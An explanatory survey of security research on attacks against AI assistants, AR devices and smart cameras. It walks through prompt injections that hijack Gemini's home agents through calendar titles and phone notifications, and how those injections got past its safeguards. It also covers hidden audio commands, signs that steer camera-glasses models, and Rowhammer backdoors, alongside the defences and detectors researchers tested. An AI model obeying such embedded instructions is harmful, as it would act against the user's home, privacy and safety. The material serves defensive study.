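The team then sent altered recordings to commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral that could search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email. The recordings made the models misuse these tools 58% and 65% of the time. A larger Mistral model with the same audio component but a different language model did so 41% of the time. Newly made recordings would probably work less often, because the team sent only ones that had already worked on its own copies of the models. It had copies because both companies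 publish the weights of these models or close relatives, so an assistant whose maker keeps its model private would be harder to attack. The team didn't play the recordings to a phone or smart speaker.

Hidden instructions can also overlap with the user's speech. In an example from *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a user asks a test smart-home agent to turn up the air conditioning while a second instruction plays. The agent switches off the burglar alarm instead.

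### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Text attacks need no special sound, and the attacker can be in another country. Nassi and colleagues sent calendar invitations to their own Google accounts and let Gemini do the rest:

1. The attacker puts instructions in the title of an invitation, which appears in the victim's calendar.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, and the calendar agent passes the title to the central model.
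3. Gemini answers, but the instructions remain in the conversation and tell the model to wait for an everyday word such as "thanks".
4. The victim says the word, and the central model has the home agent open a window.

The wait in the third step got around a safeguard that stopped one Gemini agent from directly setting off another. By the fourth step the user had just spoken, so the central model could choose an agent again. The researchers opened windows, turned on a boiler and switched lights through the Gemini mobile app. They also started a Zoom call that showed the victim on video, deleted calendar events and sent the subject line of an email to an outside server.

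The attacker needs the victim's email address and a calendar that adds invitations automatically. Users can limit automatic adding to known senders, which helps against strangers but not against a former partner or a colleague. The evidence consists of filmed demonstrations, without success rates, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that the attack isn't guaranteed to activate even when the user asks about the calendar.

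The researchers rated 14 scenarios by adapting a risk standard for cars. A scenario's impact is its worst effect on money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the victim's part in the attack. Higher scores mean an easier attack. For most scenarios, the calculation was:

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

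A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it works. The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, though only ten of the 14 threats it lists, or 71%, have that rating. It also estimates how much a full set of defences would lower the risk.

| Scenario | Risk in the original tests | Estimated risk with defences |
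|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| Showing the user on Zoom | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler or lights | High | Low |
| Deleting calendar events | Medium | Very low |

The lower ratings assume that an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The likelihood score falls to 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If any of the six scores were one point higher, the risk of an attacker opening windows would be rated high again.

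The team told Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect prompt injection.

### A way around the first fixes

Less than two months later, Or Yair, one of the three researchers, reported to Google that he had got past the new protections. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by his employer, the security company SafeBreach, describes how he put instructions in messages that appear as phone notifications. Gemini on Android can read these notifications aloud, so anyone able to send the victim a WhatsApp, Slack or text message could give Gemini instructions.

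Waiting for a "thanks" now failed every time. Through trial and error, Yair worked out that Gemini probably compared the user's reply with its own last output. If Gemini had just asked whether to open the window, a "yes" was enough. He therefore had Gemini ask that question in a language the victim didn't understand, or in on-screen text that wasn't read aloud, and then ask a harmless question aloud. When the victim answered the harmless question, they appeared to agree to open the window.

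Voice assistants suit this trick because they ask a question, then turn on the microphone and wait for an answer. A driver will probably reply without looking at the screen. The attack could again open windows and start a Zoom call. Unlike the invitations, it also saved a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled Gemini to read the user's recent messages every evening. The memory is tied to the user's Google account, so SafeBreach warns that false entries could also affect a tablet or smart speaker.

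Yair's method took far less computing power and time than the earlier estimate of a processor cluster and months of work. Google may not have adopted everything on the researchers' list, so this does not directly test their ratings, but it suggests that the ratings were optimistic. Google confirmed in November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped the attacks Yair had reported. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research.

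The tests cover Gemini in 2025, and Google has changed its models and filters since then. Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri have their own tools and checks, so the Gemini results don't show how often the attacks would work on them. The underlying weakness could affect any assistant that uses one language model both to read outside text and to choose what to do.

### Separating trusted from untrusted input

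A simple form of separation is to tell the model which material to distrust. When Chen and colleagues added a warning with examples of normal and hijacked requests, the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. They also had the model check its own answer against the user's request, which caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. The check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse an ordinary request, because a polite refusal looks normal.

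A stricter design uses two models. The first receives only the user's request, plans the steps and controls the tools. The second reads the outside material, has no tools and can return only a limited kind of answer, such as a date or a name. An instruction in an invitation could then produce a wrong date but could not determine which tool the first model uses. The limit on the answer is essential, because Gemini's agents already kept their working text separate and the invitation attack still succeeded when they returned free text to the central model.

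Another option is to compare what the assistant would do with and without the outside material, and have it check with the user before acting if the planned actions differ. Nassi and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. It requires extra computing, and the plans will also differ for legitimate reasons, such as when a user asks the assistant to turn on the heating if a message says that a guest is coming.

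Separating trusted instructions from untrusted content is harder with sound. An assistant can mark an uploaded recording as untrusted, but a hidden command played in the room reaches it through the same microphone as the user's voice. The assistant would have to establish who or what made the sound before deciding how far to trust it, so it would again depend on live-speaker and multiple-microphone checks, with the same weaknesses.

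### Limiting what untrusted content can trigger

An assistant can also follow a fixed rule that the language model cannot override, such as a ban on operating home devices or saving anything to memory once it has read an outside message. Google's first fixes were of this general kind, and they stopped the old method completely. Yair got past them because they apparently checked only the latest exchange. A rule covering the rest of the conversation would have stopped his attack, however it was worded. But it would also block a user who listens to their messages and then asks the assistant to turn on the lights, unless the assistant handled that request in a new conversation without the messages.

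*Aegis* (2026) tested voice agents in banking, IT support and logistics. Agents that could reach a database only through queries were much less likely to help an attacker steal data or impersonate someone. Attackers could still get them to waste resources or grant extra privileges, because limiting one tool doesn't prevent misuse of the others.

Owners can apply the same principle by disconnecting devices and services they don't need the assistant to use, such as windows they never open by voice.

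### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can train a model on examples of outside material that contains instructions, and reward it for keeping to the user's request. This needs no extra hardware and interferes less with normal use than a fixed rule. But users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a text, for instance to set the timers in a recipe that a friend has emailed. The model has to infer from context which instructions the user wants it to follow, and attackers can write theirs to look legitimate.

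The tests on Gemini and on the audio-language models did not compare the same model with and without this training, so they do not show how much protection it adds. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

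### Looking inside the model

The best detector that Chen and colleagues tried does not look at the words at all. Language models assign attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. An altered recording draws this weight away from the user's request. The detector measures the difference:

$$D = W_{\text{recording}} - W_{\text{request}}$$

*D* contains one difference for each of the model's attention components, and a simple classifier uses these differences to tell altered recordings from normal ones. The classifier caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered. If the test contained equal numbers of both kinds, it wrongly flagged about 2% of normal recordings.

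An attacker who knew about the detector could make the recording draw less attention. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks and, on the same assumption, wrongly flagged about 8% of normal recordings. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

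## False or misleading content in augmented reality

Attackers can target an augmented reality (AR) user's perception as well as the device's software. AR devices interpret the world and also draw over it, so a false arrow can send someone down the wrong corridor even when every model on the device works correctly. An attack on the software can also mislead the wearer. For example, a sign on a wall might cause the assistant in a pair of glasses to tell a blind wearer that a staircase is a flat path.

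Some of these attacks need a malicious app on the device. Others need only a photograph, a loudspeaker or a printed sign.

### Headsets with displays and camera glasses

The Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 headsets show the wearer a camera view of the room and can replace any part of it. Microsoft's discontinued HoloLens 2 and Snap's new Specs have transparent lenses and add light to the real view, so they can cover a sign with something brighter but cannot easily make it vanish.

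Camera glasses such as Meta's Ray-Ban line have little or no display and answer mainly by voice. An attacker cannot show a false arrow on glasses without a display, but can still mislead the assistant. Meta unveiled a third generation of its glasses in September 2026 (Shaik, 2026, *Meta reveals new smart glasses ahead of Samsung smart glasses debut*). Samsung released its first pair in November, and Apple's are rumoured for 2027 (Skarredghost, 2026, *The XR Week Peek (2026.11.17)*).

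| Attack | What the attacker needs | Tested on | Products it concerns in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual content that alters the scene | A malicious or compromised app | Vision Pro, Quest 3, Android phones | Devices that draw over the view |
| False data in a shared map | Ordinary user access and pictures of the place | Phones, partly in simulation | Any AR device whose apps use such a map |
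| Sound that disturbs tracking | A loudspeaker within centimetres | HoloLens 2, with no clear effect on Quest 3 | Uncertain, since each model needs its own test |
| Text placed in the scene | A sign or screen near the wearer | Photos from Meta glasses, sent to 12 models | Camera glasses and headsets with an assistant that reads images |

### Virtual objects that people act on

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Real?*, divide misleading virtual content into injections and overlays. An injection adds an object that isn't there, such as a fake exit sign or a copy of a toy brick on the table. An overlay changes how a real object looks. Virtual flowers can make a rubbish bin look like a flowerpot, and virtual stains can put a shopper off a product. In the team's notation, π links each object *o* that the wearer sees to the real object behind it, or to ∅ if there is none:

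$$\text{injection: } \pi(o) = \varnothing \qquad\quad \text{overlay: } \pi(o) \neq \varnothing, \text{ but } o \text{ differs from } \pi(o) \text{ in type or attributes}$$

The team built four such attacks for the Vision Pro with Apple's standard developer tools and tried them on 26 people. To carry out these attacks, an attacker must control an app on the headset that the wearer already trusts for help with a task, for instance through a malicious component that the app's developer included unknowingly.

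The attacks changed what participants did in 85% to 100% of cases, and no participant suspected an attack. Participants reached for the wrong objects, mistook one thing for another, made different purchases and took different routes. They often acted on virtual content even when they recognised it as virtual. In the navigation task, 88% walked around virtual obstacles that they knew were not physical, and people who recognised product labels as virtual still used them to choose.

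Walking around a virtual obstacle can be reasonable, since it takes only a few extra steps and an app that has been helpful so far might have a reason for showing the obstacle. People in a study may also trust a headset more than they would at home. Still, the result suggests that marking content as virtual won't be enough to stop people from acting on it.

*Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a smaller trial in which people wore a Quest 3 headset and steered a toy car through a miniature city. The headset replaced the word "hospital" on one building with "hotel". Two of the three participants did not notice, and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. The participants had no reason to doubt the label, since it looked like part of the building. Three people are too few to estimate how often the attack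 would succeed.

### Comparing the real view with the altered one

To look for virtual content that changes a scene's meaning, a device could compare the camera's picture with the picture it shows the wearer. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) introduces a dataset for testing this, called AR-VIM. It contains 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes, each pair showing a scene with and without virtual content. The content changes the scene's meaning in 241 pairs and is harmless in the other 211.

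The attacks alter a single character, a phrase or a visual pattern such as an arrow. They replace information, hide it or add something false, but single characters are only replaced, so there are seven types of attack. In one video, motorway exit 3 becomes exit 8. In others, a food label warns of milk instead of nuts, or a virtual arrow points away from the emergency room without covering the real sign. The harmless versions use similar-looking content, so detecting that something virtual has appeared is not enough to identify an attack.

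The pair's detector, VIM-Sense, works in three steps:

1. Text-recognition software reads the words in both pictures.
2. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives both pictures and the two lists of words.
3. The model describes the real scene and the virtual content, considers whether one changes the meaning of the other, and answers yes or no.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, VIM-Sense judged 88.94% of the pairs correctly. It caught 215 of the 241 attacks and wrongly flagged 24 of the 211 harmless pairs. It did best on replaced phrases, at 95%, and worst on added patterns such as a false road sign, at 77%. Reading the text separately added only two percentage points to accuracy. Accuracy fell to 63% when the researchers removed both the text and the detailed step-by-step questions, so the questions mattered far more.

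The wording of the questions also changed the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. In the standard version, the researchers told the model that users are not easily fooled. When they told it that users are easily fooled, VIM-Sense caught 13 more attacks but flagged 101 more harmless pairs. Attacks will be much rarer in daily use than in this dataset, so even with the standard version, most alarms would probably be false.

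About two thirds of the pairs came from a phone pointed at pictures on a monitor, and the rest from a Quest 3 in real places. The comparison would be harder on glasses with transparent lenses, because the real and virtual light combine only in the wearer's eye. The device has no finished picture of what the wearer sees, so software would have to estimate it.

### The benchmark of contradictory content

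A malicious app may have to share the view with an honest one. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, assume that the operating system and sensors work properly. The malicious app can draw its own objects but can't alter another app's. It can still contradict them, for example by adding the text "turn right" beside an honest arrow that points left. If *I*(*c*) is the information that a virtual item *c* conveys, the scene counts as an attack when:

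$$\exists\, i \neq j: \quad I(c_i) \perp I(c_j)$$

The symbol ⊥ means that the two statements cannot both be true. The detector is also an ordinary program. It receives only the combined picture, with no information about which app drew each part.

The team's dataset, ContrAR, contains 312 Quest 3 videos, half of which contain a contradiction. The videos simulate apps for indoor and outdoor navigation, safety inspection, shopping and a smart apartment. Ten people checked the labels and rated their agreement with them at 4.66 out of 5 on average. The researchers tested 11 models in two settings, giving them either the middle frame of each video or three frames from its beginning, middle and end. The table shows the results from each model's more accurate setting. Guessing would score about 50%.

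| Model | Frames | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 88.1% | 19.3 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 86.5% | 16.6 s |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 84.6% | 7.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 84.0% | 14.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 79.8% | 9.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 68.6% | 18.0 s |
| Grok-4 | 1 | 68.3% | 27.8 s |
| Grok-2-Vision | 3 | 66.0% | 6.3 s |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 3 | 64.1% | 14.9 s |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 59.0% | 4.3 s |
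| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 58.0% | 8.5 s |

More frames did not always help: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% with one frame but 76.6% with three. GPT-4o scored 56.4% when given only the words in the picture, so the task also requires looking at arrows and symbols. Among other mistakes, GPT-5 missed that an arrow led to a lift that was out of order. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

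The benchmark covers only content that contradicts other content. A single false arrow contradicts nothing virtual, so a detector that looks for contradictions between virtual items would let it through. To catch it, software has to know what the scene should contain. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality*, store a description of the correct scene and measure how far the current one departs from it:

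$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{1 - \mathrm{Sim}(E_1, E_2)}$$

*E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the two descriptions, and Sim is their similarity. Normal views scored 0.32 on average, while an altered route, a fake control panel and a deleted map scored between 0.64 and 1.00. The demonstration used one farm-drone scene and ten reference frames. The method might suit a factory that can record its rooms in advance, but it is unlikely to help a tourist in an unfamiliar street.

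### Warnings that arrive too late

VIM-Sense took an average of 7.07 seconds to reach a verdict in simulation, and 7.17 seconds from the press of a button in 30 trials on an Android phone. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers ten metres in that time, and 27 metres in the time GPT-5 took in the contradiction benchmark. By then they may have taken the wrong turning or stepped into the road. The delay matters less to someone assembling furniture or comparing prices, who can still change their mind.

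A narrower check can be much faster. Xiu (2025), in *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience*, describes ViDDAR, which looks only for virtual content that blocks something important. A vision-language model names the important objects, such as a stop sign, and other models mark their outlines. The system then measures roughly what share of each object *K* the virtual content *V* covers:

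$$r = \frac{\text{area}(K \cap V)}{\text{area}(K)}$$

If *r* exceeds a threshold, the system can make the virtual content transparent. The system reached up to 92.15% accuracy on 306 image pairs, with an average delay of 0.53 seconds, in which a person walks about 75 centimetres. But it would miss the false arrow beside the emergency-room sign, because the arrow doesn't cover anything.

The device could also hold new content back until the check has finished. The wearer would then never see content that the check rejects, but a correct navigation arrow would appear seven seconds late, possibly after the wearer had passed the turning. VIM-Sense also sends pictures of the wearer's surroundings to a cloud model, which many people would not want at home.

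### Limits on what apps may draw

The operating system combines every app's content into the final view, so it can enforce rules before anything appears. It could keep the centre of the view clear, cap the area one app may cover, or stop apps from drawing over each other's content. Xiu and Gorlatova describe Arya, an earlier research design that follows this approach. Arya uses the device's sensors to find real objects on a predefined safety list and modifies any virtual content that would obstruct them.

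These rules take effect without a seven-second wait for a language model, but they also restrict useful apps. A translation app has to cover the words on a foreign sign, and a decorating app has to cover the wall. If the system makes a translation transparent, the wearer sees two overlapping texts and may not be able to read either. The maker could exempt apps it has reviewed, but Wang and colleagues' attacker works through an app that people already trust, and the exemption would cover that app too.

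A rule against obstruction also misses small visual changes that alter a sign's meaning. A few added strokes can turn a 3 on a road sign into an 8 while covering very little of the sign. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid any drawing on road signs, including helpful additions such as a highlight around the correct exit.

Unlike the detector in the contradiction benchmark, the operating system can also identify which app drew each object. It could show the app's name when the wearer looks at an object, or put a coloured border around it. Wang and colleagues propose keeping such records of origin, checking interactions and educating users. A border would spoil some games and films, and it might not have helped the participants who followed content they knew was virtual very much. Asking them to confirm before a touched object opens a web page or makes a purchase would protect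 them more directly, though it wouldn't stop them from walking the wrong way.

### False data in shared maps

An attacker may not need a malicious app if a legitimate one displays content that other people have placed. Multi-user AR services store a map of distinctive visual points and the position of each virtual object, or hologram. A device sends camera pictures, motion readings and sometimes GPS coordinates to the service, which returns the holograms for that place. The service generally treats anyone who sends pictures of a room as being in that room.

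Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *That Doesn't Go There*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference. Their attacker uses an unmodified app, has the same permissions as other users and has pictures of the target place. With Google's Cloud Anchors, the attack often required only pointing a phone at a picture of the place on a monitor. Across six places, the team retrieved another user's hologram in 76 of 96 attempts and planted their own in 56 of 96. Retrieving a hologram could reveal private notes on a virtual whiteboard, and planting one could put an offensive image in a school.

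Success depended on the place. Planting worked 15 times out of 16 by a swimming pool but only once in a garden, probably because the garden had few flat surfaces. Legitimate users had trouble there too. An attacker does not need an up-to-date photograph. When the team changed some objects in the scene, the attacks still worked, though total successes fell to 56 for retrieving and 48 for planting.

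The attacker can also partly control when the hologram appears. The team added a marked sheet of paper to the picture and later placed the same sheet in the real room. Victims then saw the planted hologram in 78 of 96 attempts. Without the sheet, they still saw it about half the time, so the timing was far from exact.

Google builds the map for its Geospatial service from its own Street View pictures, which ordinary users can't change, so the team could only retrieve holograms there, by faking the phone's GPS position as well as the view. Mapillary, a mapping service owned by Meta, accepts pictures from the public. With Mapillary's permission, the researchers uploaded 15 picture sequences with false coordinates in a fenced-off test area, and the service accepted all of them. It also added a stop sign to its map after they edited one into a series of photographs.

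To show how this could affect a wearer, the researchers swapped the coordinates of a grassy field and a gas line, so that a sign saying it was safe to dig appeared beside the pipe. They simulated this display in a viewer they built from Mapillary's open-source software, because Mapillary had no public AR viewer. The uploads show that the service did not check where pictures came from, but no actual AR product displayed the false sign.

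The researchers propose using a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the scene and so can detect that a monitor is flat even when the room shown on it looks deep. They trained a model on colour and depth pictures from a HoloLens 2 and tested it on three scenes it had not seen before. It reached 84% precision (how often its classifications are right) and 80% recall (how many cases it finds). Many phones have no depth camera, and the check would not stop someone from uploading edited files to Mapillary. To prevent that, a service could accept changes only from trusted contributors, but its map would then grow more slowly.

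The researchers reported their findings to Google and Meta, which may have added checks since 2023. The tests used phones, but a headset app that relies on the same map would receive the same false data. Rules against virtual content blocking the view of real objects would not help much, because a virtual sign placed beside a pipe can mislead without covering anything.

### Sound that resets a headset's position

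Sound can disturb the motion sensors that a headset uses to track its position, much as it disturbs a camera's image stabiliser. Inside an accelerometer, a tiny mass on springs moves when the device speeds up. A tone of frequency *F* that matches the springs makes the mass vibrate and adds a false signal to the true acceleration *s*:

$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A\cos(2\pi F t + \varphi)$$

The device reads the sensor at regular intervals. If *F* is an exact multiple of the reading rate, every reading falls at the same point in the vibration's cycle, and the false part of the reading becomes a constant, *A* cos φ. The headset then registers a steady push that doesn't exist.

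In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with open-source tracking software and a recorded ten-second walk. A constant error of 2.1 metres per second squared would by itself put the wearer 105 metres from their true position (½ × 2.1 × 10²). The final position error was about 1.1 metres because the software also used the camera images. With errors above about six metres per second squared, the sensor readings conflicted so much that the software lost track and reset its position to the starting point. A second open-source system did not reset, and virtual objects flew out of view.

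The team then played a tone at a HoloLens 2 on a remote-controlled toy car. The headset reset its position in more than 90% of trials, so a virtual wall that it should have left behind stayed in front of it. In another demonstration, a virtual keyboard drifted up and down, which would make typing difficult. The attack did not require installing an app or touching the headset.

However, the speaker was only five to ten centimetres away and played at 85 decibels. The reset happened only when the headset was moving and the speaker was at about half its maximum volume or higher. The tone was audible, although rock music largely masked it. Few attackers could hold a speaker that close to a walking person's head without the person noticing. The Quest 3 showed no clear response, possibly because of its casing or the sensor's position, so the HoloLens result is weak evidence about other headsets.

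*False Reality* (2025) describes a related danger in virtual reality. Headsets warn wearers before they leave a safe area, but the warning depends on the same position estimate, so false motion readings could lead someone past the boundary. Camera glasses without an overlay have no virtual objects to keep in place, so an attacker would gain little from disturbing their motion sensors.

### Signs that an assistant obeys

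Camera glasses are more exposed to text in the scene because the assistant sends a photograph to a vision-language model when the wearer asks about what is in front of them. A poster in view can therefore carry a prompt injection. The attacker has to put text where the camera will capture it but needs no app, account or access to the device.

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker doesn't know the wearer's exact question but can guess it from the place. Near stairs, people with poor sight may ask whether the way is clear, and near an exit sign they may ask which way to go. The team had a language model propose short texts for each kind of place and kept those that worked best across many likely questions. They printed these texts, put them up indoors, took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses and sent the photographs to 12 models.

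The table shows how often six of the models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The last two columns cover questions about safety near stairs, for photographs taken within two metres in good light.

| Model | All tasks, 1 m | All tasks, 2.5 m | Stairs | Stairs, with text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% | 29% | 100% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 29% | 88% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
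| GPT-4o | 26% | 0% | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 0% | 62% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 2% | 23% | 4% |

Distance mattered more than lighting or angle, because small text is hard to read from far away. A bigger sign would presumably work from further away but attract more attention. A model that resisted the attack on one task could still fail on another. Gemini 3 Flash was never wrong about the stairs, but it gave the wrong exit direction 54% of the time and described people negatively on command 92% of the time. Most of the rates for single tasks are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on only 26 photographs.

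A wearer with good sight could read an English sign and become suspicious, so the team also tried Chinese and German text, which many wearers would not understand, and fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. The models could read these signs too, but the main results do not separate them from ordinary signs.

The text filter in the table finds writing in the photograph, has a language model score each piece for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs any piece that scores above 0.7. It reduced the attacks sharply on most models. The researchers say that the filter has a limited effect on normal use but don't report how often it blurs harmless text. This matters because a sign such as "Do not enter" is also an instruction, and a blind wearer needs to hear it. They also did not test the filter against an attacker who rewrites the text to score below the threshold.

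The team sent the photographs directly to the models rather than through the glasses' own assistant. A commercial assistant may use a newer model, add its own filters or shrink the picture until the text is illegible. The results show a weakness in the models that can carry over to camera glasses, but they do not measure how often the attack would succeed on Meta's or Samsung's products. A filter for instructions would not help against a sign that points the wrong way to the exit, which would mislead a sighted person as well as the assistant.

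## Tampering with the device and copying its model

An attacker who controls a device's software can change what goes into the AI model, or what the device does with the model's output, without altering the model itself. This attacker doesn't need patterned shirts, hidden commands or misleading signs, which all act on a device that is working as its maker intended.

Control of one device can also put others at risk. An attacker can buy a camera, copy its model and study the copy at home with white-box access. Every other camera that runs the same model has the same weak points.

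### Changing what surrounds the model

A camera's decision to alert its owner comes down to a short rule:

$$\text{alert if} \quad s(x) > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{label} \in A$$

Here *x* is the picture, *s* the model's score, θ the confidence threshold and *A* the list of things the owner wants alerts for. Someone in a patterned shirt has to find an *x* that lowers *s*, but someone who controls the camera can raise θ to 0.95, so that a person who scores 0.82 triggers no alert. They can also swap the labels, remove people from *A*, give the model an old picture of an empty driveway or block the alert after the model detects someone. These changes work for anyone who walks past, whatever their clothes or the light, and the owner's live view can still look normal.

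The HiddenLayer researchers who tried to get past a Wyze camera with a picture of a dog also made some of these changes. *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a flaw in the set-up process of the Wyze Cam V3 Pro gave them full control of its software. They found the detector, which recognises people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces, and two settings files that held its thresholds and labels. By editing these files, they suppressed detections and made the camera report a person as a package.

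Wyze had fixed the flaw in January 2024, before the team could report it, but the team still had a camera without the update. The Wyze Cam V4 came out that March with the same flaw, and Wyze had to fix it again. A company can lose a fix this way if it builds a new product from an older copy of its code, so it should test each new product for flaws it already knows about.

### The dog and the car

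With control of the camera, the team could run the detector on any picture and read its exact scores. The camera alerted its owner only when the score for a person was above 0.5. A face alone didn't trigger a person detection. The researchers then pasted pictures of other objects over people to see which lowered the score most. They printed the most effective ones and held them in front of the lens.

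A photograph of a dog cut the person score to 0.45, just too low for an alert, and the detector reported a pet with a score of 0.74. When the team masked out the photograph in the same image, the person score was 0.81. With a photograph of a car, the detector found no person and reported a vehicle with a score of 0.87. When the car was masked out, it detected the person with a score of 0.82.

The control mask hid as much of the body as the photograph did, so the drop came from what the photograph showed, not from covering the person. But these are single images, and the effect changed with small differences in distance and angle. Tracey and colleagues judged the props too unreliable for a real attack. An owner with pet or vehicle alerts switched on might also have received one of those instead.

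The test used ordinary photographs as props rather than patterns computed from the detector's internals, so it is weak evidence of what a more determined attacker could do with a copy of the model. Editing the settings was far more reliable but required control of the victim's camera.

### Copying the model file

The most direct way to copy a model is to take its file. The Wyze detector was inside a larger program file, in the chip maker's own format. Tracey and colleagues worked out an older version of that format and wrote a small program to read the model's layers. They also downloaded the detection files for two camera models from the manufacturer. The V4's software was not yet on Wyze's support site, so they removed the camera's memory chip and read it directly.

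Even basic facts in such a file help an attacker. The detector on the older V3 camera shrinks every picture to 448 by 256 pixels. If the lens covers 90 degrees, a shirt half a metre wide and four metres away spans only about 28 of the 448 pixels across, so fine detail in a pattern printed on it would not help the attacker.

An attacker who has the model file may still need to do more work before using it to design an attack. The newer V3 Pro software relied on a special AI chip that the team could not imitate on a computer, so they ran the detector on the camera itself. To compute a pattern from gradients, an attacker would have to rebuild the model in ordinary AI software and check that the rebuilt version produces the same outputs. This takes skill, but one person needs to do it only once for each version of the model.

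### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who can't get the file can try to imitate the model instead, a method called model extraction. They send it many inputs *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q<sub>n</sub>*, record the answers of the original model *f* and train a new model *g* to give the same ones:

$$\min_g \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(q_i),\, f(q_i)\big)$$

Shah and colleagues copied two small models in this way. The original handwritten-digit classifier was right 99.3% of the time and the copy 90%, although the copy's file was only about a third of the size. A classifier for three hand gestures was harder to copy. The original was right 92.37% of the time and the copy 69.23%, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. If the team scored both on the same test data, the copy agreed with the original on between 62% and 77% of gestures.

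The team computed its altered inputs on the original models, so the study doesn't show whether attacks prepared on these copies would have worked. Huckelberry and colleagues' substitute model did produce working attacks, though they were weaker against a person detector.

An ordinary camera also reveals little with each attempt, since an attacker who sees only whether an alert arrives learns at most one bit. If the camera sends no more than one alert every five minutes, 10,000 attempts take almost 35 days. Feeding pictures straight into the chip is much faster but requires opening the device.

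Hiding the scores helps only until someone takes control of the software. The Wyze camera's detector passed labels and positions to the main program without scores, but the researchers switched on a debugging log that listed the scores.

### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change the model's weights while the model is running. DRAM, a common type of memory chip, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same row of memory, it can disturb the charges in the next row and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch.

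IEEE Computer Society's *AdvML* (2025) summarises a review by Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti, who describe how an attacker can use such flips to plant a backdoor in a model after its release. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a detector with a backdoor might work normally until someone carrying a certain symbol comes into view.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on its position and on how the weight is stored. In the usual 8-bit format, the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit makes it 4, while flipping the first makes it −123. Many larger models store weights as 32-bit decimals, where a single flip can turn 0.5 into about 170 billion billion billion billion. Quantising weights to 8 bits therefore limits the damage from any one flipped weight, though it gives only patchy protection against printed patterns. But quantised models usually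 also keep some decimal scaling factors, and flipping a bit in one of those can change a whole group of weights.

To use Rowhammer, the attacker needs to run a program on the target device and have a good idea of where the weights are in memory. Some of the memory cells there must also be prone to flipping. The attacker would normally use a copy of the model to choose which bits to flip beforehand. Very small chips that store their data in static RAM, a different type of memory, are not vulnerable to this attack. Someone with the device in hand could cause faults in other ways, for example by briefly disturbing its power supply.

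An attacker with full control of a camera would have no reason to flip bits, because editing a settings file is easier. Bit flips would be more useful to an attacker whose program has only the rights of an ordinary app.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Editing settings | Full control of the victim's device | Missed or mislabelled people on that device |
| Copying the model file | One device of the same type, or its software | An exact copy for preparing white-box attacks |
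| Copying from answers | A way to send many inputs and see the results | An approximate copy |
| Flipping bits in memory | A program on the victim's device, or the device in hand | A damaged or secretly altered model until the device reloads it |

### Fourteen thousand cameras

*Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes how a single operator took over at least 14,530 Dahua devices, mostly cameras, between 17 June and 22 July 2026, or about 415 a day. Among the devices Hunt.io could locate, the largest share was in Ukraine. The company could reconstruct the campaign because the operator had left their files open on the internet.

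The operator got into 12,324 of the devices, or 85%, by guessing passwords. The operator got into another 1,923 through two login flaws that had been public since 2021, and reached the remaining 283 through Dahua's cloud service. None of the three routes involved the cameras' AI models.

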